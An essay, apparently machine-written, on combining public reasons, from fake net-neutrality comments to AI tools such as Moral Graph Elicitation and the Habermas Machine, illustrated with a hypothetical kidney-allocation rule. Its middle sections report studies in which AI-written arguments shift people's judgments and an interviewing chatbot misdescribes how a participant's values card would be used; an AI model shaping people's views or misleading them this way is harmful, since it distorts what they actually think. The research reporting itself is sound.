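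An agency with a duty to answer objections could also answer each one carefully and still adopt the rule it originally intended, because the duty doesn't require it to agree. Shapiro, in *When Will They Listen?*, found that agencies respond well to comments asking for clarification but are less likely to change the substance of a rule. On regulations that attract a lot of public attention, they are least likely to give way to comments that challenge the rule's legal basis.

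### The net neutrality comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites, or charging companies more for faster speeds. The agency received over 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

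There were fake comments on both sides. An industry group called Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million comments for repeal, or about 50 cents each. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million against it. Investigators could not identify the source of another 1.6 million against repeal.

The companies that Broadband for America's campaign hired copied names and addresses they already held and claimed that these people had agreed to take part. One company used information from a data breach. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly about the fraud. Three of the firms responsible for fake comments agreed to pay a combined $4.4 million. According to internal documents, the campaign was meant to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. Its organisers evidently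 thought that numbers mattered politically, despite what agencies tell commenters.

If the comments had been votes, the fake ones would have outnumbered the genuine ones by about four to one. Fake comments do much less damage when officials answer arguments instead of counting comments, because a million copies of an argument need only one reply. But this works only if officials recognise the copies. Schneier on Security (2021) said that investigators had detected the scheme because it was relatively crude, and warned that AI was making it possible to produce genuine-seeming comments at scale. A language model can now word each comment differently, so officials may have to read many of them to see that they all make the same point.

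### When two people give the same reason

Agencies already merge comments. ACUS recommends software that groups identical or nearly identical ones, and allows an agency to display a single example as long as its published total includes the copies. Grouping is easy enough with form letters, but harder when people write in their own words.

Suppose the hospital invites comments on its proposed waiting-time rule for kidneys, and 100 people each submit one reason:

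| Reason | For or against the rule | Submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Other patients would gain more years of life | Against | 28 |
| The rule ignores dependants | Against | 18 |
| A long wait means years of suffering on dialysis | For | 17 |
| People should keep their place in a queue | For | 15 |
| A long wait is a sign of urgent need | For | 11 |
| Some hospitals put patients on the list late | Against | 11 |

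The most common reason is the gain in years of life. But someone could argue that three of these reasons are versions of "waiting time matters", and someone else could reply that years of life and dependants are both about how much good a transplant does. The ranking changes each time:

| Grouping | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| All six separate | Years of life (28) | Dependants (18) |
| Waiting reasons merged | Waiting time (43) | Years of life (28) |
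| Waiting reasons merged, and benefits merged | Benefits of the transplant (46) | Waiting time (43) |

Nobody has changed their mind, and the totals are still 43 for the rule and 57 against. If the hospital reported only the leading reason, whoever chose the groups would decide what the public appeared to care about most.

A reasonable test of whether two statements give the same reason is whether the same reply would answer both and the same new fact would weaken both. If doctors found that the patients who have waited longest are usually in a stable condition, this would greatly weaken the argument from urgency but not the argument about keeping one's place in a queue. By this test, the three reasons about waiting are different. Someone who writes only that a patient has waited a long time could mean any of them, so the hospital would have to ask which.

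Labelling reasons by topic can be worse than merging similar ones, because it can group people who are on opposite sides. A summary could combine under "fairness" the 15 people who want patients to keep their place in the queue and the 11 who object that some patients joined it late. The hospital might then reply that it values fairness too, and never deal with late listing, which it could fix by measuring waiting time from the first day of dialysis. So merging can hide an objection even if nobody counts the reasons.

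People who mention suffering on dialysis may be thinking of pain, exhaustion or lost work, and the test doesn't determine how finely to divide such reasons. That depends on what the groups are for. Someone writing replies needs to separate reasons that need different answers, while someone looking for broad themes can merge more of them. *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025), for example, sorted 1,378 explanations from designers into six themes. If the hospital keeps the original statements, it can regroup them later and check whether its conclusions depend on the grouping.

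### Whether numbers make a reason stronger

In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon imagines that equipment in the transmitter room of a television station has fallen on Jones's arm and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. To free him now, the station would have to interrupt its broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and the match has an hour left. His injury won't get worse if he waits, but the shocks will continue.

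Scanlon thinks the station should free Jones at once, however many people are watching. In his theory, an action is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it, and people may object only on their own behalf. The viewers therefore can't combine their complaints. Each viewer's complaint about missing fifteen minutes of football must be compared separately with Jones's complaint about another hour of agony, and Jones's is far stronger.

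If we add up complaints, whether Jones should wait depends on the size of the audience. If the extra hour is 10,000 units bad for Jones and the interruption is 0.1 units bad for each viewer, then Jones should wait if there are more than 100,000 viewers. Most people find this hard to believe. A defender of adding can answer that our intuitions about very large numbers are poor, and that we already accept some serious injuries for the sake of small benefits to many people, as when workers sometimes get hurt building transmitters. Scanlon replies that exposing people to a small risk, with reasonable precautions, is different from leaving a particular person in agony.

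Comparing complaints one by one also makes it hard to justify a choice when the complaints are equally strong. If we can save either one stranger or two others, each person has the same complaint about being left to die, so it is unclear why we should save the two. Scanlon says that the second person in the larger group breaks the tie, because otherwise her presence would make no difference to the decision. In 2000, Michael Otsuka objected that this amounts to adding complaints together, which Scanlon wanted to avoid, since her complaint affects the decision only when combined with someone else's. Some philosophers, including Alex Voorhoeve, take a middle position, on which complaints add up only if they are serious enough compared with the strongest complaint on the other side. This gives plausible answers in both cases, but somebody has to decide how serious a complaint must be to be included.

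The kidney rule could raise the same question. Suppose checking when each patient started dialysis would delay routine test results for 10,000 other patients by a day, but would ensure that one patient who joined the list late got a kidney. On Scanlon's view, the hospital should make the checks. If complaints add up, the hospital needs to know how bad a day's delay is before it can decide.

On both views, the effects on people matter, not how many people write in. A thousand letters about Jones would not make his shocks more painful, and viewers who don't write still miss part of the match. The number of submissions is a poor guide to how many people a decision affects, especially if some of those people are too ill to write.

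Numbers can also be evidence that a claim is true. Suppose ten commenters each have a 60 per cent chance of being right about whether a medical forecast is too high, their errors are independent, and beforehand either answer seemed equally likely. If all ten think it is too high, the odds that they are right are

(0.6 / 0.4)¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1

If nine of them copied the tenth, the odds are only 1.5 to 1. A hospital that merges similar comments should therefore record whether people reached the same view separately. Like the jury theorem, this argument holds only if there is a right answer. If there isn't one, a high count is evidence only that many people share a concern.

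For democratic reasons, some people think agencies should pay attention to concerns that many commenters share. An article from the Center for Progressive Reform argues that agencies should take public views and preferences more seriously. This seems right when a rule depends on a choice between values and the arguments leave several answers open. But people decide for themselves whether to comment, so the number of comments doesn't show how much of the public supports a view. A hospital that wanted to measure public support would do better to survey a random sample and keep the results separate from its assessment of the reasons.

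### Reasons based on false facts

Suppose the 28 people who mentioned years of life had read that the rule would shorten the average recipient's life by five years, but the true figure is six months. If the hospital discards their submissions, it ignores something they care about, but if it counts them unchanged, a mistaken figure will influence the decision.

It is better to give them the correct figure and ask again. Support for the rule rises from 43 to 71 if they would all accept a loss of six months for a fairer queue, and to 57 if half of them would. The hospital can't tell from the original submissions how many would accept it, because the people who wrote "other patients would gain more years of life" didn't say how many years would be too many to give up. If the hospital can't contact everyone, it should at least report the reason alongside the correction and say that it doesn't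 know how many people would still object.

Counting reasons also requires distinguishing false claims from unproven ones. When commenters told the EPA that states might drop out of its ozone plan, nobody could be certain they would. Deleting the objection because its premise was unproven would have been a serious mistake. An agency can answer such an objection by explaining what it would do if the prediction came true.

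A false name is a separate problem from a false claim. ACUS allows an agency to rely on a comment that it knows someone submitted under another person's name, if the agency says so and publishes an anonymous version. This is sensible if the comment points out an error in a calculation, since anyone can check it. But suppose a comment says "I have been on dialysis for seven years, and the waiting is worse than the treatment". Its value as evidence depends on whether the writer has been on dialysis. So a procedure that accepts anonymous arguments may still need to verify who is speaking when people describe their own experience.

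### Who writes and who is left out

People who comment on regulations are not a representative sample of those affected. In 2006, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee reported that businesses submitted more than half of the comments on forty less prominent US regulations, and that agencies tended to change their rules in the direction businesses wanted. This doesn't prove favouritism, because businesses may have supplied better evidence. But small patient groups rarely have the staff to produce such evidence.

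The official advice to commenters favours people with training and time. EPA recommends scientific evidence, clear headings and replies to opposing views, and says comment periods often last just 30 days. NRC, the US nuclear regulator, gives similar tips and asks people to address trade-offs. Both agencies also invite commenters to explain how a decision would affect them, which takes less expertise. Still, a kidney specialist can write ten pages on survival rates, while a patient exhausted after dialysis may manage only "I can't keep doing this". A reader could easily mistake the longer comment for the stronger reason.

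Form letters are one way for people without such skills to take part. In a statement on the website of Free Press, a media advocacy group, several organisations asked agencies not to treat comments from the general public like fraudulent ones. They said participation is especially important for Black, Latino, Indigenous and other communities that harmful policy changes affect disproportionately. The statement is advocacy, not a measurement of who sends form letters, but it identifies a real drawback of ignoring them. A thousand identical letters from dialysis patients add no new argument after the first, but they suggest that the problem affects many people.

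Giving more weight to groups that rarely comment would correct only part of the imbalance. If dialysis patients are half of those affected but sent 10 of the 100 submissions, the hospital could count each of theirs nine times as much as anyone else's, so that they make up half the total. But weighting can't add a reason that none of the ten submissions mentions, such as living too far from the hospital to get on its list early, even if other dialysis patients have that reason.

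The hospital would have to go and ask. If one patient in twenty has a certain reason, a random sample of 60 patients will include at least one of them with probability

1 - 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

The patient still has to mention the reason, so an interviewer may need to ask about particular difficulties, such as travel, as well as inviting general comments. Some affected people can't speak for themselves, including patients who are too ill and people who will need a kidney in ten years. Others can represent them, but a representative's guess about their reasons is weaker evidence than their own words, so the record should show who stated each reason.

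### When a machine writes the reasons

A language model can interview far more people than a hospital's staff could and summarise their answers, but it can also change what those people think. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, October 2025) tested experimentally whether machine-written arguments affect judgments of common sense, on which ordinary people are as expert as anyone.

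They took 100 questions from two standard tests of common sense, with one correct and one incorrect answer to each. One question asked where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer was a bedroom. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote an argument for each answer and an argument against it. For the bedroom, the argument against was that people in many households share one. Participants then rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading the argument for it, the argument against it, or both. The researchers collected 3,000 new ratings and compared them with earlier ratings of the same answers without any argument. The table gives the change in the average rating on each of the two tests:

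| Argument shown | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| For | -0.26 and -0.44 | +0.47 and +0.45 |
| Against | -1.39 and -1.08 | -0.49 and -0.45 |
| Both | -0.75 and -0.65 | +0.05 and -0.17 |

Arguments in favour of an answer raised people's ratings of wrong answers but slightly lowered their ratings of correct ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is plausible, readers take it to be only plausible. Showing arguments for and against together also lowered the ratings of correct answers, by about two-thirds of a point or more.

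The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so differences between the two groups of participants might explain part of these changes, but they can't easily explain why incorrect answers scored almost a point higher with an argument for them than with an argument against. The experiment included no arguments written by people, so it doesn't show that a machine's arguments are especially persuasive. It also tested common sense, not values, and moral verdicts may be harder to change. In the research on fracking and similar issues, fewer than one in ten people changed sides after reading reasons for both. But a rating can fall by a point without changing someone's verdict, and a system that records how strongly people hold each reason would detect that smaller change.

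If a person says "B has waited longer" and an AI interviewer replies with a polished argument for counting the wait, she may become less sure of something she had thought obvious. An argument against counting it may lead her to give up a reason she would otherwise have kept. The interviewer should therefore record her answer before offering any arguments, and store later answers separately. The later answers are still worth recording, since the argument may be a good one, but they are not evidence of what she thought beforehand.

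Any check on whether the interviewer's wording is neutral has to use people, because another model may respond to the wording differently. When Palta and colleagues put the same questions to 17 language models, arguments in favour of correct answers raised the models' average ratings, although they had lowered people's.

Summaries can influence people too. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers to questions on 20 divisive issues. When the models had little instruction, liberals on average approved of answers from GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama more than conservatives did, while Grok's answers did not lean that way overall. Approval was much more even for answers with one short paragraph for each side, differing by less than 5 per cent on average between the two groups. People's approval of these answers was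 less than 10 per cent below their approval of answers that simply took their side.

The study is only indirect evidence about how a model would summarise public comments, because these answers were not summaries of what participants had said. It suggests that asking for both sides can correct a political tilt, but a summary with one paragraph for each side could still omit minority reasons. In the kidney example, the paragraph against the rule might discuss years of life and dependants but omit late listing, so the summary would include the verdict of the 11 people who mentioned it but not their reason.

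Asking people whether a summary is fair may not reveal that it omits someone's reason. Stray and colleagues found strong correlations among participants' ratings of whether they approved of an answer, whether it was fair and whether it included their view. A person who likes a summary may therefore say that it includes her view without checking. Asking her to point to the sentence that contains her reason would be better.

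### Requirements for a procedure

Someone assessing a procedure for combining reasons can check whether it does the following:

- It keeps every original statement and links each summary to the statements behind it.
- It reports the number of people separately from the number of copies and the number of distinct reasons.
- It explains how it decides that two reasons are the same, and tests whether another grouping would change the result.
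- It answers every reason that could change the decision, even if only one person gave it.
- It says whether small complaints from many people can outweigh a serious complaint from one.
- It corrects factual mistakes and, where possible, asks the people who made them what they now think.
- It looks for affected people who have not submitted anything.
- It records people's own answers before a machine offers them arguments, and lets them correct its summary of what they said.

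## Procedures that have been tried

In the early 2000s, the United States allocated kidneys according to patients' time on the waiting list and the years of life they could expect to gain. According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), people objected that this might discriminate against the elderly and overlook urgent cases. Public consultations with patients, doctors and advocates led to a new algorithm that weighs ten variables, a process that took twenty years.

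Researchers have since used language models to collect and combine people's views much faster. In Collective Constitutional AI, people vote on principles. In Grounded Constitutional AI, Moral Graph Elicitation and the Habermas Machine, people explain their views in their own words, and a model helps combine those explanations.

### Voting on principles

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic used Collective Constitutional AI to involve the public in writing a model's constitution. Participants proposed short statements about how an AI should behave and voted on one another's statements through Pol.is, an online platform. The procedure favoured statements supported by people who otherwise voted differently, a rule known as bridging. The researchers then trained a model on the resulting constitution. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) describe this procedure as a rival to their own in *What are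 human values, and how do we align AI to them?*

Suppose 100 voters fall into a group of 80 and a group of 20. One statement gets 78 votes from the larger group and none from the smaller. Another gets 45 from the larger group and 12 from the smaller. The first wins on total votes, 78 to 57, but a bridging rule would choose the second because a majority of each group supports it.

Bridging protects minorities from a large, uniform majority, but it can reward vagueness. The resulting statements included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". People who disagree about what is right can all vote for the second one. Klingefjord and colleagues also object that such a constitution doesn't specify which principle has priority when several apply. The vote resembles the premise-based procedure, except that the trained model, not the group, derives the verdicts. The vote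 also leaves out people's reasons for supporting a principle.

### Turning reasons into principles

Grounded Constitutional AI, which Bell and colleagues published in January 2026, starts from reasons. It extends Inverse Constitutional AI, in which a language model guesses what principles could explain people's choices and researchers keep the ones that predict those choices best. Such guesses can miss the real reason, as in the "flurk" example. Bell and colleagues therefore used the explanations that annotators had written for their choices in HelpSteer2:

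1. A language model rewrites each explanation as one or more general principles.
2. An algorithm groups principles that have similar meanings.
3. A language model summarises the five principles closest to the centre of each group as one candidate principle.
4. For each of the original comparisons, a language model picks the answer that fits the candidate better, or abstains if the candidate is irrelevant.

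A candidate's score depends on how often the model's picks match people's choices:

score = correct predictions / (relevant comparisons + 9)

Adding 9 to the denominator penalises principles that rarely apply. A principle that applies to three comparisons and predicts all of them scores 3/12 = 0.25, while one that applies to 200 and predicts only 120 scores 120/209 ≈ 0.57. This helps filter out principles that predict well by chance, but it also penalises a good reason that matters only in unusual cases.

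The first step loses information too, because Bell and colleagues instruct the model to leave out specific details. "B has spent seven years on dialysis" might become "give priority to those who have waited longest", which could mean years on dialysis or years on the waiting list.

Bell and colleagues recognised that ordinary conversations rarely raise questions of safety or fairness, so they added a second source. Before talking to any of the models in a survey called PRISM, people had described the principles they wanted AI to follow. A language model split these descriptions into single principles, and an algorithm designed to keep different sets of values represented grouped them. There were no choices for these principles to predict, so Bell and colleagues scored each group by how similar its principles were. They treat this score as a rough sign of consensus, but it only shows that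 the people whose principles were grouped together said similar things, not that anyone else agreed. The final constitution took five principles from each source.

They then showed 51 people this constitution and one that Inverse Constitutional AI had produced from the HelpSteer2 choices alone. For personal use, 41 preferred the grounded constitution and 10 preferred the other. For governing AI across the United States, the split was 40 to 10, with 1 tie. People also rated the grounded constitution higher on moral grounding, by 43 to 2 with 6 ties.

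Only the grounded constitution drew on the PRISM survey, so these results don't show that reasons made the difference. All 70 answers that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness came from people explaining why they preferred that constitution, and those themes were much more common in PRISM than in HelpSteer2. Fairness, for example, came up in 11.5 per cent of the PRISM descriptions and 0.7 per cent of the HelpSteer2 explanations. To isolate the effect of reasons, the researchers would have to compare a constitution based on choices alone with one based on the same choices and their reasons, without using PRISM for either.

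The grounded principles did no better when another 50 people rated principles one at a time. Bell and colleagues report no significant difference on six of seven criteria, but their intervals favour the choices-only principles on two, clearly on fairness (by 0.25 points on a five-point scale) and narrowly on resistance to distortion. They conclude that the quality of a constitution depends on more than the quality of its individual principles.

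A simpler explanation is that the choices-only constitution is repetitive. Its ten principles include preferences for "a detailed, well-explained answer", "detailed informative content" and "paragraphs and elaboration". Few people would object to any one of these principles, but someone reading all ten would notice that none mentions harm.

Bell and colleagues also trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on each constitution. The two versions did about equally well on tests of knowledge and social bias. The researchers then gave them 100 requests designed to provoke unsafe answers, and judged that 11 per cent of the grounded version's answers contained harmful or violent suggestions, compared with 37 per cent of the other's. The PRISM principles could also explain this difference.

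None of the people whose reasons went into the constitution had approved it. Bell and colleagues call it a candidate that people still need to discuss and ratify, and they leave how to ratify it fairly to future work. They also warn against reading the scores as public support, because the scores apply to principles that the contributors never saw.

### Asking which value is wiser

Moral Graph Elicitation, which Klingefjord and colleagues introduced in March 2024, lets participants check how a model has interpreted them. Each participant chose one of three questions that ChatGPT might receive, from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son refuses to do his homework, or someone asking what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A chatbot based on GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. If the participant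 replied with a slogan, the chatbot asked about a choice they had made and what they had paid attention to when making it.

The result was a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to in a certain kind of situation. Klingefjord and colleagues include only considerations that matter for more than practical convenience. For someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, a card could include whether the place allows an intimate conversation, but not whether it's open. The format also separates ideas that share a name. One person's card for honesty might be about how strong the evidence is, and another's about how listeners could misunderstand.

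A language model merges two cards only if people following either one would pay attention to exactly the same things. This is stricter than grouping principles by similar meaning. Participants can also object, and when the researchers showed them the merged cards, 95 per cent felt well represented.

To settle conflicts, participants judge which of two values is wiser in a given context. GPT-4 writes a story about someone who moves from one value to the other, and participants say whether that person became wiser. If most say yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second. The values and arrows form the "moral graph".

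The researchers then rank the values with PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages. A value's score is the share of time that someone wandering around the graph would spend there. With the usual setting, they follow an arrow 85 per cent of the time and otherwise jump to a value at random. They also jump if there is no arrow to follow.

Suppose that people consider four values for allocating kidneys:

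- List: who joined the waiting list first
- Dialysis: who has been on dialysis longest
- Suffering: who is suffering most
- Relief: whose suffering a transplant would relieve most

Participants judge Suffering wiser than List and wiser than Dialysis, and Relief wiser than Suffering. If each value gets a score of b from random jumps, then

List = Dialysis = b

Suffering = b + 0.85 × (b + b) = 2.7b

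Relief = b + 0.85 × 2.7b ≈ 3.3b

Dividing by the total gives Relief 41 per cent, Suffering 34 per cent, and List and Dialysis 12.5 per cent each. Relief won only one comparison and Suffering won two, but Relief comes first because it beat Suffering, which had beaten the other two. This assumes that Relief is also wiser than List and Dialysis, though nobody was asked to compare them. Klingefjord and colleagues say that the assumption held for one such step and needs more research.

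Their trial involved 500 Americans representative in age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes, and the final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Among people who had considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". It rose in the PageRank scores as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the procedure can find expertise without choosing experts in advance. The result is promising, but it concerns only one value and one question.

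They also report that 89 per cent of participants thought the graph was fair, even if others judged a different value wiser than theirs. The body of the paper describes a narrower question, in which each participant saw their own value beside two neighbouring values, one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and said whether its position was fair. An appendix gives the same percentage for a different question, whether people whose value had lost endorsed the winning value over their own.

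According to the body of the paper, participants approved the position of one value after seeing three of the 85. They did not approve the whole graph, and they had no other graph to compare it with. They also did not judge how an AI would behave, because the researchers had not yet trained a model on the graph. Participants rated the procedure above two versions of the Pol.is vote, which the researchers ran with 300 people each. But only the moral graph participants had a personal interview, which may be why they felt better represented.

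The stories could have influenced the judgments too. In one example, a person worn out by strict routines discovers astronomy and learns that curiosity motivates her better than discipline. It would be just as easy to write about someone who was curious but accomplished nothing until she learned discipline. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk of bias, which is serious because machine-written arguments can change people's judgments even about common sense.

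An interview published in full shows another difficulty. A participant began by saying that abortion is murder and that God forbids it. After several questions, the chatbot offered her a card about helping users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that she could not encourage anyone to follow a false religion. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and would not guide conversations with everyone, though the purpose of the procedure is to build a shared target for training. She then accepted the card "but only with fellow Christians", a restriction that doesn't appear on the published card.

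Klingefjord and colleagues present this as finding the personal value behind an ideological statement. But the participant may have stated her real reason at the start. A procedure that records what people pay attention to has no obvious way to record a belief about whether abortion is murder, even when that belief determines the verdict.

The kidney case has a similar problem, since administrators who agree about which values matter may still weigh them differently. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that some conflicts have no balancing value, particularly where one side must lose. They expected such conflicts to appear as cycles of arrows and suggested settling them by voting or by using separate models for different people. In the trial they found one small cycle, which they ignored.

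All three later contributed to *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, December 2025), which argues that AI systems and institutions need structured descriptions of values instead of bare preferences or unstructured text. It uses the 2024 trial as its main example and calls this general approach "still mostly theoretical". One of its open questions is whether moral graphs would work with larger and more diverse populations.

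OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme, which funded ten teams to design forms of public participation, supported the original work. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviews the programme, identifies several assumptions that the teams shared but seldom discussed, and encourages other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry.

### Drafting a statement for the group

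The Habermas Machine looks for a statement that a group will endorse. Researchers at Google DeepMind named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published the results in *Science*. Groups of about five people discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

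1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, usually with reasons.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. Another model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings.
4. The participants see the leading drafts and rank them.
5. They write criticisms of the winner, and the system drafts revised statements in the same way.
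6. They rank the revisions, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The voting rule prevents similar drafts from splitting the vote, without anyone having to decide which drafts are the same. Suppose three of the five people want to allocate kidneys by waiting time and two by years of life gained, and the model drafts three versions of the first view and one of the second. If each of the three people preferred a different version, and only first choices were counted, the years-of-life draft would win with two votes, while the other drafts would get one each.

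An earlier version of the system combined predicted scores instead of rankings. Tessler and colleagues explain in the 2026 paper that this assumes one person's strength of feeling can be compared with another's, and that it may reward people who exaggerate.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one, 75 groups each had a human mediator, who received training and could earn a bonus for writing statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time. The AI's statements were longer on average (126 words against 105), but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

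Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative. The article's summary says the raters also found them fairer, but the detailed results show no significant difference in whether the statements fairly summarised the opinions or included the minority's view.

In three sets of groups, people chose the statement revised in response to their criticisms over the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have preferred it because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote criticisms, but the system used them for only some of the revised statements. Participants ranked those statements above the ones revised without the criticisms, which is good evidence that the content of the criticisms mattered.

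People's views also moved closer together, which did not happen when they exchanged opinions without a mediator. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side, so if 80 per cent agree with a claim and 20 per cent disagree, the gap is 60 points. A larger gap does not necessarily mean better reasoning, since it also grows when a minority gives way, and support for the majority position did increase. The statements still gave minority opinions weight in proportion to the minority's size at first, and more than that after the criticisms.

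This early work used versions of Chinchilla, a language model that is now several generations old. The same team reproduced the main findings in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public. The team's 2026 paper reviews these experiments and adds that the simulated election in step 3 contributed most to the statements' popularity.

Later critics have mostly questioned the system's aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several of their arguments. Volpe argues that Habermas himself did not think discussion should aim at consensus, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's autonomy. Palomo Hernández points out that the choices of training data, target and voting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for.

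*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) says the rounds of criticism encourage people to think beyond their first opinions, but notes that participants never interact directly. *Computation and Deliberation*, a commentary in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistics and argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships involved in deliberation.

These are fair objections to using the Habermas Machine as a substitute for discussion, but they matter less if its purpose is to find a statement that people who disagree can accept. Even then, people must be willing to take part, and *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study in which participants were less willing to join a deliberation run with AI, especially if they were sceptical of AI.

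Taking part also requires time, however many opinions the model can process. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that people must read, write and return as the discussion develops, and explores delegating deliberation to AI representatives. That would save time, but a representative can only predict how someone would answer a new objection, and may miss that hearing it would have changed her mind.

### How the procedures compare

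| | Collective Constitutional AI | Grounded Constitutional AI | Moral Graph Elicitation | Habermas Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What do people submit? | Proposed principles and votes | Choices with written reasons, and general statements of values | Interview answers, which a model turns into values cards | Opinions with reasons, then criticisms |
| How does it merge submissions? | It selects statements with support across groups of voters | It groups similar principles and summarises each group | It combines cards that a model judges to express the same value | A model drafts statements from everyone's opinions |
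| How does it settle conflicts? | By voting, but with no order of priority among the chosen principles | It scores principles but doesn't resolve conflicts between them | Participants judge which value is wiser in a context | A simulated election, then real rankings |
| Who approves the result? | Participants, one statement at a time | Nobody yet | Participants, but only the position of their own value | The group, by ranking the statements |
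| What did researchers measure? | In Klingefjord and colleagues' comparison, trust and whether people felt represented | Preferences between constitutions, ratings of principles, and model behaviour | Whether people felt represented and thought their value's position fair | Endorsement, preference over human mediators, and changes in agreement |

The differences matter most for reasons that only a few people mention. In the imaginary consultation about the waiting-time rule, 11 of 100 people objected that some hospitals put patients on the list late. In a vote on principles, this objection would be kept only if someone proposed a remedy, such as counting from the first day of dialysis, and people on both sides supported it. That seems possible, since the change would make the queue fairer. In Grounded Constitutional AI, the objection's chances would depend on how many comparisons involved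 late listing. If only five did, its score could not exceed 5/14, or about 0.36.

A moral graph could rank the objection highly even if few people raised it, provided that others judged it wiser than following the queue. The Habermas Machine can use the objection only if someone in the group raises it. If the 100 people were split randomly into groups of five, each group would have about a 45 per cent chance of including one of the 11. Someone who raised the objection could complain if the first statement left it out, so the revised statement would probably mention it. But the group might still endorse a statement that waiting time, years of life and late listing all matter, and the hospital would still not know whether A or B should get the kidney.
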